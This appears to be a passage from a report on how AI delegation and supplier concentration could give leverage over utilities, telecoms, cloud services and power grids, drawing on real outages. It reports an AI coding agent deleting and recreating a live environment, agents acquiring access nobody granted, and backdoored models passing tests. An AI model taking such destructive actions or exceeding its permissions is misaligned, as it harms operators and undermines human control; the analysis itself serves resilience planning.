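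Thapa and colleagues recommend what they call bounded deployment as the default for dangerous or irreversible actions. In practice, this means giving the system narrow permissions and few connections, requiring approval for risky steps, and making sure staff can undo its changes. Rate limits are one form of this. Bounded deployment would stop delegation from turning into loss of control, provided the operator didn't relax the limits each time the system did well.

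The evidence behind the review is uneven. Of the 226 sources it included, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence and only 40 with who controls the outcome, though a source could count under several headings. According to the review, these numbers show what researchers have written about, not how often it happens.

### Many operators buy from one supplier

Each operator's purchasing department picks the product that suits it. Without any operator intending to create a common supplier, one company ends up able to change or withdraw software that hundreds of services rely on.

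In the 2024 British survey, outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three cloud providers made up 73% of those that firms named, compared with 44% for the top three model providers and 33% for the top three data providers, according to Financial Reporter. Models were much less concentrated than the cloud services they often run on, but their true concentration may be higher than the survey shows, because two vendors can build their products on the same underlying model. A utility that bought from both to have a backup would still depend on that one model.

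To find out, the utility would need an inventory of each product's components, including its models, data and outside services. Such an inventory is called an AI bill of materials, and Thapa and colleagues describe the tools for compiling one as immature.

Suppose 500 water utilities each face a 1% chance per year that a faulty model update will stop their pumps. If they all use unrelated models, about five will fail in a typical year, and the chance that all 500 will fail together is practically zero. If they all use the same model and receive the same update, all 500 will fail together about once every 100 years, and none will fail in the other years. Both cases average five failures a year, but recovery is harder when the utilities share a model, because neighbours can lend crews and generators to five towns but nobody has enough for 500.

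An intruder would also gain more by breaking into the shared supplier than into any single utility. Thapa and colleagues include this among the main ways AI could spread failures between organisations, though they found only 23 sources on such failures and call the evidence sparse.

Sharing a supplier does make it easier for the towns to bargain together, which is one of Emerson's ways to reduce dependence. They could demand staged updates, with ten utilities receiving each new version a week before the others. This would catch many faulty updates, but it wouldn't help if the supplier deliberately withdrew the model. To protect against that, the towns would need the right to keep running their current version on their own machines, or a second supplier whose product they had tested on the same pumps.

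Sabien expects the market to become concentrated, because every major AI company is trying to build one model that is best at everything. If one succeeded, a utility that insisted on a second supplier would have to pay for an inferior product as a backup.

### AI writes and maintains the software

Software that an AI model writes may be ordinary software that runs without the model. If a model writes ladder logic for a pump controller, the result is a set of fixed, readable rules. The pump will keep starting when the water level reaches three metres, even if the model's supplier switches off the model or goes out of business.

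The utility, through its own engineers or a contractor, has handed over to the AI system the knowledge of how its software works and the ability to change it. The utility needs both when a part fails, a new pump arrives or somebody discovers a security hole. This leverage builds slowly, and the utility may not notice it until it needs a repair.

Code review is the obvious safeguard, but it takes more time as the amount of code grows. Suppose a utility makes 20 software changes a week and an engineer needs half an hour to review each one, or ten hours in total. If AI raises the number to 200, review takes 100 hours, which is the work of two and a half full-time engineers. A manager who bought the AI to save on engineers is unlikely to hire more, so the existing reviewer will probably start to skim.

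Testing helps only with conditions that the testers think to include. Thapa and colleagues make this point about AI models with backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that an attacker planted during training. Such a model can pass its tests if they don't contain the trigger for that behaviour. Control software could fail in the same way, for example by working normally until a tank reaches a certain level on a certain date.

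Amazon's retail website provides a real example of a milder problem. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had deleted the reference before the staff meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon replied in a blog post quoted by Fortune that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It said that only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

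Amazon nevertheless described the cause of that incident as unrelated to AI, because its own systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because although the engineer made the change and the safeguards failed to contain it, the bad advice came from an agent. An engineer who knew the system well would have had a better chance of noticing that the wiki was out of date than one who mostly approved an AI's work.

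To avoid this dependence, a utility could keep the last version known to work and require a named engineer to explain each change before it reaches the controller. It would also need to give that engineer enough time to understand the changes, which would reduce the savings.

### An agent gains access nobody meant to give it

An agent can acquire permissions without anyone deciding to delegate a task to it. It might find a password in a file, inherit the account of the employee who started it, or exploit a flaw in another program, as some models did during security tests in 2026. Employees can also give an AI system information without approval. Staff at a power company, for example, might paste network details into a public chatbot to solve a fault. Security specialists call such unapproved use shadow AI.

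An AI agent with permission to change a live system can disrupt it even when nobody is attacking. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to GeekWire, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

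Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, specifically a set of permissions that somebody had configured wrongly, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It added that storage, databases and computing had kept working and that no customer had contacted Amazon about the interruption.

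The two accounts can both be true. The newspaper's sources emphasise that engineers let an agent act without intervention, while Amazon emphasises that the access controls were wrong and doesn't deny that Kiro made the changes. A person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the sources also said that the AI's output hadn't gone through the approval a human worker's would normally need. If so, the agent had too much access and its work wasn't checked enough.

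Accounts of the second outage conflict more sharply. The Decoder reports that employees told the Financial Times it involved another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, which is a much narrower denial.

Losing a spending tracker for 13 hours is much less serious than losing electricity, but the case is still evidence against Sabien's claim that, in practice, it is "never acceptable to go backwards". Amazon took back some authority after the interruption by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This was easy because customers weren't relying on the agent to keep Cost Explorer running from minute to minute. A utility would find the same correction much harder if its pumps stopped whenever its agent lost access.

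A utility can limit the damage by giving each agent its own account, with permissions that cover one task and expire when the task ends. It can also separate the control network from the business network, so that a password stolen from the business network can't be used to operate the pumps. Even an agent with full access to a pump's controller can't use it to override a float switch wired directly into the pump's power supply, which cuts the motor when the tank is full.

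## How failures spread through telecoms and cloud services

Almost everything in a utility's control loop needs a network, though a float switch wired into a pump's power supply works without one. Readings from a remote tank travel over a leased line, a radio link or a mobile connection. An engineer changing a setting from home has to log in, often through another company's service. Banks, hospitals and airlines need the same few network services. Cloud providers, which rent out computers in their own data centres, often supply several of these services. When one of the services stops, working equipment can become unreachable.

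### What each service does

A mobile network's masts only handle the radio signal. Central computers, called the core network, check that a phone's SIM card belongs to a customer, track which mast the phone is near, and connect its calls and data. If the core fails, the masts may keep transmitting, so a phone can show full signal but be unable to call anyone. A card terminal or pumping station that relies on a SIM card would be cut off in the same way.

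Each network on the internet announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and machines called routers use those announcements to choose a route for data. A wrong or missing announcement can cut off a service whose own computers are fine. In April 2026 a configuration change at an outside network provider disrupted access to Microsoft 365, a package of email and office software, for 27 minutes, according to Microsoft's notice in Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026). Ordinary software with too much authority to act caused another outage. A bug in Microsoft's automated maintenance system withdrew routes from far more devices than the job required, according to PGH Networks' *Microsoft Blames the Latest M365 Outage on a Maintenance Bug*, an IT contractor's summary of press coverage.

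The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that routers use. Programs also use it to look up each other's addresses, so a missing entry can make a working database unreachable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* explains that an AWS outage in October 2025 began when three programs that update DNS entries interfered with each other. Other AWS services took hours more to recover after engineers had restored the database service.

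An identity service checks who a user or program is and issues a temporary digital pass that other services accept. When Microsoft's failed in September 2020, many people couldn't sign in, though those already signed in could mostly keep working. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* traces the failure to an update meant for an internal test group, which a defect in the deployment system sent to every group at once. The automated rollback then failed too. Many customers couldn't read Microsoft's progress reports because those also required a login.

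Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, lost its internet, mobile and landline services on July 8, 2022. The consultancy Xona Partners, which reviewed the outage for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that staff upgrading the network had removed a filter from some routers. Those routers then flooded the core routers with more routing information than they could process, and the core crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, many of them for a day or more. Debit payments stopped across the country because Interac, the national debit network, relied on Rogers. Many Rogers customers also couldn't reach emergency services, because the company's masts were still transmitting and customers' phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to a rival's network.

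The engineers had lost remote access to the equipment they needed to repair, because their management network ran through the core network that had failed. Rogers had originally rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk. After the early phases went well, its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating to low risk for the phase that brought down the network. Operators could similarly relax the limits on an AI agent after its early tasks go well.

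### How overload spreads

When some servers fail, their users don't go away. Load-balancing software sends their requests to the servers that remain. Let u be the utilisation, meaning the share of each server's capacity in use, and let f be the fraction of servers that fail. The same total load now falls on a fraction 1 − f of the servers:

load on each surviving server = u / (1 − f)

The survivors are overloaded when this exceeds 1, which happens once f is greater than 1 − u.

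With 100 servers at 80% utilisation, the tipping point is therefore 20 failures. If 10 servers fail, the other 90 run at 89%, and users may notice nothing. If 25 fail, the remaining 75 would have to run at 107%. Some of them stop responding, which raises the load on the rest to 114% when 70 servers are left and 133% when 60 are left. The failures continue until someone turns requests away or adds capacity. Running at 50% would let the company lose half its servers safely, but it would need 160 servers for the same work, and the extra 60 would look like waste in every normal month.

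The formula assumes that engineers know how much load a server can carry. Suppose a hidden defect makes each server lock up at 90% of its rated load. The system then tips when u / (1 − f) exceeds 0.9. At 80% utilisation, it can lose only 11% of its servers instead of 20%, and no dashboard would show the change.

Recovery is also harder than it looks. If 80 of the 100 servers are down, the other 20 face four times the load they can carry, and a server that restarts under that load is likely to fail again. Engineers have to turn away three-quarters of the requests or bring servers back in large groups. They can limit the damage beforehand by dividing servers into zones that don't accept each other's traffic. But then one zone can't use another's spare capacity, so a small fault that the whole system would have absorbed may take a zone down.

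A fault at a shared supplier can bring down many operators at once, even when no system is overloaded. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many of the crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff at airlines, hospitals and banks had to repair them by hand, which took days in some cases.

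### Two networks that need each other

Cloud data centres need telecoms lines, and telecoms companies now use cloud services. When Microsoft's Azure failed for eight hours in October 2025, the outage affected at least one airline, an airport and a large telecoms company, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* (2025). Data centres and telecoms networks also need electricity, and grid operators need telecoms.

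*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models how failures spread between two networks whose nodes depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node is paired with one in the other network, and if either fails, both do. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest connected group in its own network. When some nodes fail in the first network, their partners in the second fail too. Those losses can cut off more nodes in the second network, whose partners in the first then fail, and this continues back and forth until no more nodes are cut off or none are left.

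If each node has k links on average, placed at random, a single large network keeps a connected core until a fraction 1 − 1/k of its nodes has failed. For a coupled pair of such networks, the threshold is 1 − 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, these thresholds are 75% and about 39%. A single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing as more nodes fail, but the coupled pair's core still contains about 31% of the nodes just before the threshold, and one small further loss destroys it. A single network with the same initial damage would still have 54% of its nodes in its core.

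The model leaves out most of what engineers do to prevent this. It has no repair crews, second suppliers or batteries, though batteries kept many phone masts in Spain and Portugal working for a few hours after the Iberian blackout of April 2025 began. It also assumes that every node depends on a partner. Later work by some of the same researchers found that if enough nodes can work alone, the collapse becomes gradual again instead of sudden. This is a good argument for generators at phone masts and for pump controllers that keep their last settings when the network fails. But the model also leaves out overload, so a real pair of networks could collapse sooner. The 39% figure is a useful warning that two networks, each tested alone, may be much weaker together, but it can't be used to predict when any actual network would fail.

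### Microsoft 365, November 12, 2026

Microsoft's outage in November 2026 closely followed the overload formula. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a fix on its gateway servers, which handle incoming connections for email and other Microsoft 365 services. The fix contained a defect that, under certain loads, made an internal process use up a server's processor and memory until the server stopped responding. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without visible trouble. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained that load tests had missed the defect because they used weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

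At 01:07 UTC on November 12, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused delays in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. Software automatically moved Teams traffic to a backup gateway that the email service, Exchange Online, also used. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for routine work, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. In its *Post Incident Report* (2026), Microsoft maintained that the gateway could normally have handled the missing capacity, the extra traffic and the daily North American peak together. This is plausible, since the system in the earlier example, at 80% utilisation, could safely lose 14% of its servers, though not if a defect had lowered the tipping point to 11%.

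The failure began at 16:20 UTC, about 15 hours after the Teams traffic moved. As servers stopped responding, traffic-management software sent their requests to other servers, which also failed. Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units by region to contain this kind of failure, but a separate fault kept the division from working, according to NDTV Profit's *A Hidden Software Bug From July*. Once North American capacity ran out, requests went to other regions and overloaded them too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American gateway servers were unresponsive.

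Engineers took until 19:20 UTC to establish that the problem was missing servers, not a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and put it back into use. Servers that returned too early failed under the backlog of requests. Staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and one vice-president described the response as a "fog of war". Teams had moved to another gateway and worked for most of the outage, but Exchange Online couldn't move, so most email users had no fallback until the main system returned.

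The Microsoft outage affected users for 23 hours and 50 minutes. British health services cancelled some operations and used paper records, and a Toronto hospital network declared an infrastructure emergency, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The outage also affected the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely on Microsoft. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses of about $7 billion, or roughly $290 million an hour. Such a quick estimate depends on a guess about how much work people only postponed, and Microsoft eventually delivered all the queued business email.

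Microsoft's explanation changed over the following week. It first blamed a network capacity upgrade, then a combination of the July defect, extra traffic and an unrelated fault that had removed 14% of capacity. In its final report, Microsoft attributed the 14% loss to planned maintenance. Early accounts also applied the 80% figure to the whole gateway, while the final report applied it to North America. Microsoft quickly ruled out an attack, but its public statements during the outage gave wrong details about the cause.

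Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans, among other repairs, to make its failure zones smaller and to give engineers AI agents that analyse data on the system's health. People took three hours to diagnose the outage, so Microsoft may be tempted to let these agents restart servers or redirect traffic as well.

### The nationwide ground stop

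A day later, a flood of messages disrupted American air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs high-altitude flights from 22 regional centres, which receive radar and radio signals over a network that the contractor L3Harris maintains. On October 21 an L3Harris technician had tried to install a new router at El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. The router failed to configure itself, so he suspended the work.

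He tried again on November 13. Nobody knew that a fault in the main fibre line was causing the trouble, and he "ultimately forced it through", FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress, as quoted in WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. The router then flooded the backup copper line with signals. A broadcasting function that the network didn't need but was on by default helped the flood spread, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*. Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres.

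The FAA stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Some 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and controllers brought them down using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking the El Dorado site and another in Amarillo, Texas, that had received new equipment three weeks earlier. The network never went down completely, but the FAA stopped departures because controllers could no longer rely on its data. In a service where safety depends on accurate data, a party that could make the data unreliable might have nearly as much leverage as one that could cut it off.

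Sources differ on how many flights operators cancelled that day. Gulf News' *Microsoft, FAA, and Chase outages highlight vulnerabilities in critical systems* gives about 9,200, from the tracking service FlightAware, while the FAA counted 12,462. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, major airlines made 9,082 of the cancellations in the FAA's count. That is close to FlightAware's figure, so smaller operators probably account for most of the difference. The FAA adds that the ground stop didn't cause all of the cancellations.

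The companies also dispute the cause. Bedford's preliminary finding was improper configuration and a bad installation. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and asked the manufacturer to change its software, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, replied that the device had worked as the installer configured it and that it had received no such request. These explanations are compatible, since a faulty line, a forced installation and incompatible routers could all have been necessary for the failure. But each party has money at stake. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress on December 2 that his department must watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*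 (2026). He was also asking for $50 billion to modernise the system.

Technicians had installed 68 of the same devices on the FAA network without trouble, much as Rogers had completed the early phases of its upgrade. A router problem in 2009 had already led the FAA to adopt safeguards for design changes, but Bedford now doubts that they have been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

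The FAA's backup lines have also failed along with its primary ones. In September 2025, two cut cables disabled both the primary and secondary data paths for the Dallas area, American Airlines' chief operating officer wrote in a letter quoted in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. A year later, a single severed cable in New Jersey knocked out both primary and backup circuits, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026). A backup circuit doesn't protect against a cut cable if it runs through the same cable as the primary.

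### Chase, Apple and Google Cloud

On November 16 a software bug in a hardware system at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, slowed transfers and online banking. Customers of other banks also reported trouble, which made it look like a wider banking failure. Bank of America and Zelle, a service for sending money between US bank accounts, said their own systems were working. Their customers had delays when the other party to a payment used Chase. The next day an internal update at Apple disrupted its iCloud storage, App Store and Apple Pay, according to NDTV Profit. Neither company has published a report as detailed as Microsoft's, so it is hard to tell how much worse either failure could have been.

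Nobody has linked the four incidents, and none of the organisations blamed hackers. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings* (2026), Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of its outage, and the FAA's Bedford reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related" the day after the ground stop.

Earlier, on October 20, a smaller fault, a power problem at one Google data centre in London, affected 38 of Google's cloud services, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). It disrupted banking apps, including those of Lloyds and the online bank Revolut, and video links used by courts. Revolut's card payments failed across Europe. Customers in other countries had chosen Revolut, but may never have known that their payments depended on a data centre in London.

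### Accidents as evidence about deliberate control

A controller's leverage would depend on how much harm losing a service causes and how long it takes to get a fallback working, and these outages give real figures for both. Microsoft took almost 24 hours to restore email, even though its engineers had full access to its servers and a strong incentive to work quickly. Someone who deliberately took control of the same system could also revoke the engineers' access, which Rogers engineers lost by accident, and recovery would probably take longer.

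CityNews concludes that a deliberate attack "could do far worse" than an ordinary glitch. That is plausible, because an attacker can pick the busiest hour and disable the backup first. But an attacker would have to find a weakness and might also need the right conditions to trigger it. Microsoft itself didn't know about the July defect, and setting it off also took extra traffic and missing capacity. An AI system that already read the gateway's code and load data would be better placed to find such a weakness, even without authority to change anything.

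Cascades are better suited to sabotage than to bargaining, because whoever causes one may not be able to stop it. Microsoft couldn't restore its own service on demand, so an extortionist who had caused the same outage could not have promised to end it within an hour of being paid. Threatening to cause an outage might work, but once it had begun, the extortionist would have little to offer in return for payment.

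An identity service is much better suited to bargaining. Whoever administers it can lock out one customer, leave the others working, and restore access within minutes of a concession. The customer's computers and data would stay intact. None of the November outages tested how an organisation would respond to this kind of pressure.

They also don't show what anyone would concede under threat. The estimated $7 billion loss was spread over thousands of organisations in more than 70 countries, most of which had no practical way to negotiate together. A threatener would more likely have bargained with Microsoft. Its losses from lawsuits, refunds and departing customers could be much smaller than its customers' losses, so it might refuse a demand that they would have wanted it to meet.

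## Electricity, fuel and water

An electricity grid stores almost none of the energy it carries, so its operators have only seconds to correct a serious imbalance. A fuel depot may hold several days' supply, and a town's water tank perhaps a day's. These stores weaken a threat to cut off supply, because they give crews time to get a fallback running before customers run out.

### How a grid stays in balance

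The generators in large power stations spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current. The standard is 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If demand suddenly drops, the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

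How fast this happens depends on the energy stored in the rotation. Let S be the generating capacity that is running, H the number of seconds for which the stored energy could replace that capacity, f the normal frequency and ΔP the shortfall in power. At first, the frequency falls at this rate:

f × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Suppose a country runs 30 gigawatts (GW) of generation with an inertia constant, H, of three seconds, and a 1.5 GW power station fails. The frequency starts to fall from 50 Hz by about 0.42 Hz a second. European grids begin disconnecting customers automatically at 49 Hz, which this grid would reach in 2.4 seconds if nothing else reacted. If the grid were part of a 300 GW network with the same H, it would take 24 seconds. Neighbouring countries connect their grids partly to gain that time.

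Automatic equipment therefore has to respond first. Europe's primary frequency control must start within two seconds and deliver its full response within 30, according to *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). A central controller then adjusts selected power stations every few seconds to bring the frequency back to normal. Scheduling software works out the cheapest output for each station, and in much of the United States it does this every five minutes. Protective relays work separately, each acting on measurements at its own location without an instruction from the control room.

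AI is best established in forecasting. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes models that predict demand for single neighbourhoods or even buildings from weather, holidays and people's habits. The grid operator still decides which power stations to start. But if a model forecasts 28 GW for a day when customers need 30 GW, the operator may have too few stations ready, and some take hours to start. Operators keep reserves for such errors, so a bad forecast alone would rarely cause a blackout.

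Scheduling programs mostly use conventional optimisation, and AI tools can advise the people who run them. Frequency controllers and relays follow fixed formulas. Today, AI directs equipment mainly at the edges of the grid, for example in batteries that charge when electricity is cheap and discharge when it is expensive. Tesla's Autobidder software forecasts prices, places market bids on behalf of batteries and then operates them. AI may come to direct equipment from control rooms too. Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* describes a discussion among grid-security specialists about how, rather than whether, to change US security standards so that operators can use AI in the systems that monitor or control the high-voltage grid.

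### Inverters under remote management

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts for the grid. Many manufacturers stay connected to their inverters over the internet to monitor them and update their software. A household inverter might handle 5 kilowatts, but a manufacturer connected to 300,000 of them could switch off 1.5 gigawatts on a sunny afternoon, the same amount lost in the example of the failed power station.

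Reuters reported in May 2025 that somebody in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. The episode led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye, and Reuters couldn't establish how many inverters it affected. It looks more like a quarrel over sales than an act of state, but the owners who had paid for the equipment had no say in it. US officials have also worried about state sabotage. According to Rankiteo's *Siemens and OpenAI*, a post on a security vendor's blog, President Trump declared a national emergency in August 2026 over foreign-made grid equipment and software.

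### Data centres that leave the grid

Data centres can also upset the balance by suddenly cutting their demand. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches at both ends kept trying to reconnect the line, which is normal because many faults clear on their own. This fault persisted, and the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared each short circuit within 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts of demand still disappeared, all of it from data centres.

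The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that the data centres' own equipment had disconnected them. Data centres switch to batteries when the voltage dips and usually return to grid power when it recovers. But equipment at some sites counts the dips, and after three within a minute it typically switches the site to backup power until a person reconnects it. About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. The grid's frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators lowered the voltage manually.

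It happened again on a larger scale on July 22, 2026, when one power line failed in northern Virginia and demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts on the grid run by PJM, which covers all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. An initial drop of nearly 3,000 megawatts raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to switch to their generators. PJM took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits.

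Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus, so thousands of devices reacted the same way at the same time. Neither event involved an attack or a decision by an AI system. But a company that owned enough data centres could cause the same swing deliberately, and so could software with authority to move their computing work or switch their power supply. In the earlier bargaining formula, the threatener's own loss would be small, because the data centres would keep running on diesel.

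PJM lost less than 4% of its load and handled the loss well. The amount of load a grid can safely lose depends on its condition at the time, as events in Spain had shown the year before.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all their grid electricity. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises the official investigation by 49 experts, led by people from two operators the blackout hadn't affected. The experts found no single cause. The blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage.

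Operators control voltage with reactive power, a part of alternating-current power that does no useful work. Voltage rises where equipment supplies reactive power and falls where equipment absorbs it. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, so their voltage tends to rise when they carry less electricity.

Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. A faulty inverter control set off the first episode, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain. Both measures also left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose.

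Spain had little available to bring the voltage down. Its solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Staff had to connect the shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. According to ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), only 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and this higher limit left little margin before generators disconnected to avoid damage.

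At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation in Granada went offline. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, and the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the full blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the Granada loss. The three generation losses totaled 2,010 megawatts, about 8% of the demand Spain then lost.

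Automatic load-shedding cut off customers to support the frequency, as designed. But disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, so it is a poor remedy for high voltage. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to ENTSO-E's final report. That was too short to count as a voltage violation on Europe's incident scale, which requires more than 30 seconds.

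The obvious lesson is to automate voltage control, as the panel's recommendations suggest, but that doesn't require AI. A switch that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set limit is about as complicated as the controller on a water tank, and an engineer can read the rule it follows.

Small solar installations also disconnected. The companies running local distribution networks had no live readings from those below one megawatt, and part of the panel's evidence about them came from an inverter manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore had information about the grid that the operators lacked, a modest example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

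After 11 months, the experts still couldn't explain some of the generator disconnections because fault records were missing, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). An operator who suspected an AI system of causing a blackout would have to decide within hours whether to remove the system, probably with worse evidence.

Engineers restored Portugal's transmission network by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00, just under 12 and 15½ hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. Some generators that should have been able to start without outside power failed to, and grid companies had trouble communicating with each other. But the grid had suffered no widespread damage and nobody was working against the repair, so these times are closer to a best case than to a forecast of recovery from sabotage.

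### Phones and emergency calls

During the Iberian blackout, many mobile masts in Portugal ran out of power before the grid returned because their batteries last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from customers' phones to compare the country's four mobile operators. At the worst point, just over 16% of MEO's customers had no service, compared with nearly 30% at NOS, almost 70% at Vodafone and more than 90% at DIGI. DIGI's network was out for more than a day, possibly because its core network had failed as well as its masts.

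All four companies lost grid power at the same moment, and all four switched off 5G to save energy. Most of the difference between them came from their batteries, generators and backup sites. A threat to the same grid would therefore have given much more leverage over DIGI than over MEO. The harm also grew with time, from about one Portuguese mobile user in ten without service two hours after the collapse to more than one in three by evening.

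Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025) reports that Portugal's telecoms regulator found people on fixed lines had great difficulty reaching the emergency number, but calls went through where at least one mobile network still worked. The internet's core held up better. In a study Hohlfeld describes in *When the Lights Went Out*, traffic to core internet systems fell by up to 70% but never stopped.

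### What control of a grid would allow

As with an identity service, a controller could bargain more effectively by cutting off electricity selectively than by withholding it from everyone. Many smart meters contain a switch that lets the utility disconnect a single household remotely. Someone with authority over those switches could cut off a whole district and reconnect it at will.

False or missing readings could do as much damage as false commands. In August 2003, an alarm program at an Ohio utility stopped working without anyone noticing. For more than an hour, operators didn't realise that lines were failing, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

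Withholding some power to raise prices is subtler than cutting it off, because the lights stay on. Suppose a company sells 5,000 megawatts into a market at $60 per megawatt-hour and earns $300,000 an hour. If it withdraws 500 megawatts and the price rises to $150, it earns $675,000 an hour from the remaining 4,500. Enron's traders arranged for a power plant to shut down during California's electricity crisis in 2001, when supplies were already short. Software that bids for batteries and power stations with many owners could learn to withhold power in a similar way without any owner asking it to. Regulators look for such withholding, but they would have to distinguish it from ordinary maintenance.

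Local hardware limits all these kinds of control. Relays disconnect equipment regardless of control room orders, and crews can open or close many switches by hand. The United States also has roughly 3,000 electric utilities, with different equipment and separate control rooms. But hardware protects equipment better than it protects supply. Spain's generators disconnected to avoid damage, and the country lost power. Human operators are another limit. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes them as a non-digital barrier between an attacker and the equipment, and as a source of resilience during and after an attack. Utilities that replace them with AI may lose some of that protection and resilience.

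### Two estimates of the damage

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a January 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that a grid attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cost $100 billion. That is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any grid cyberattack on record has caused.

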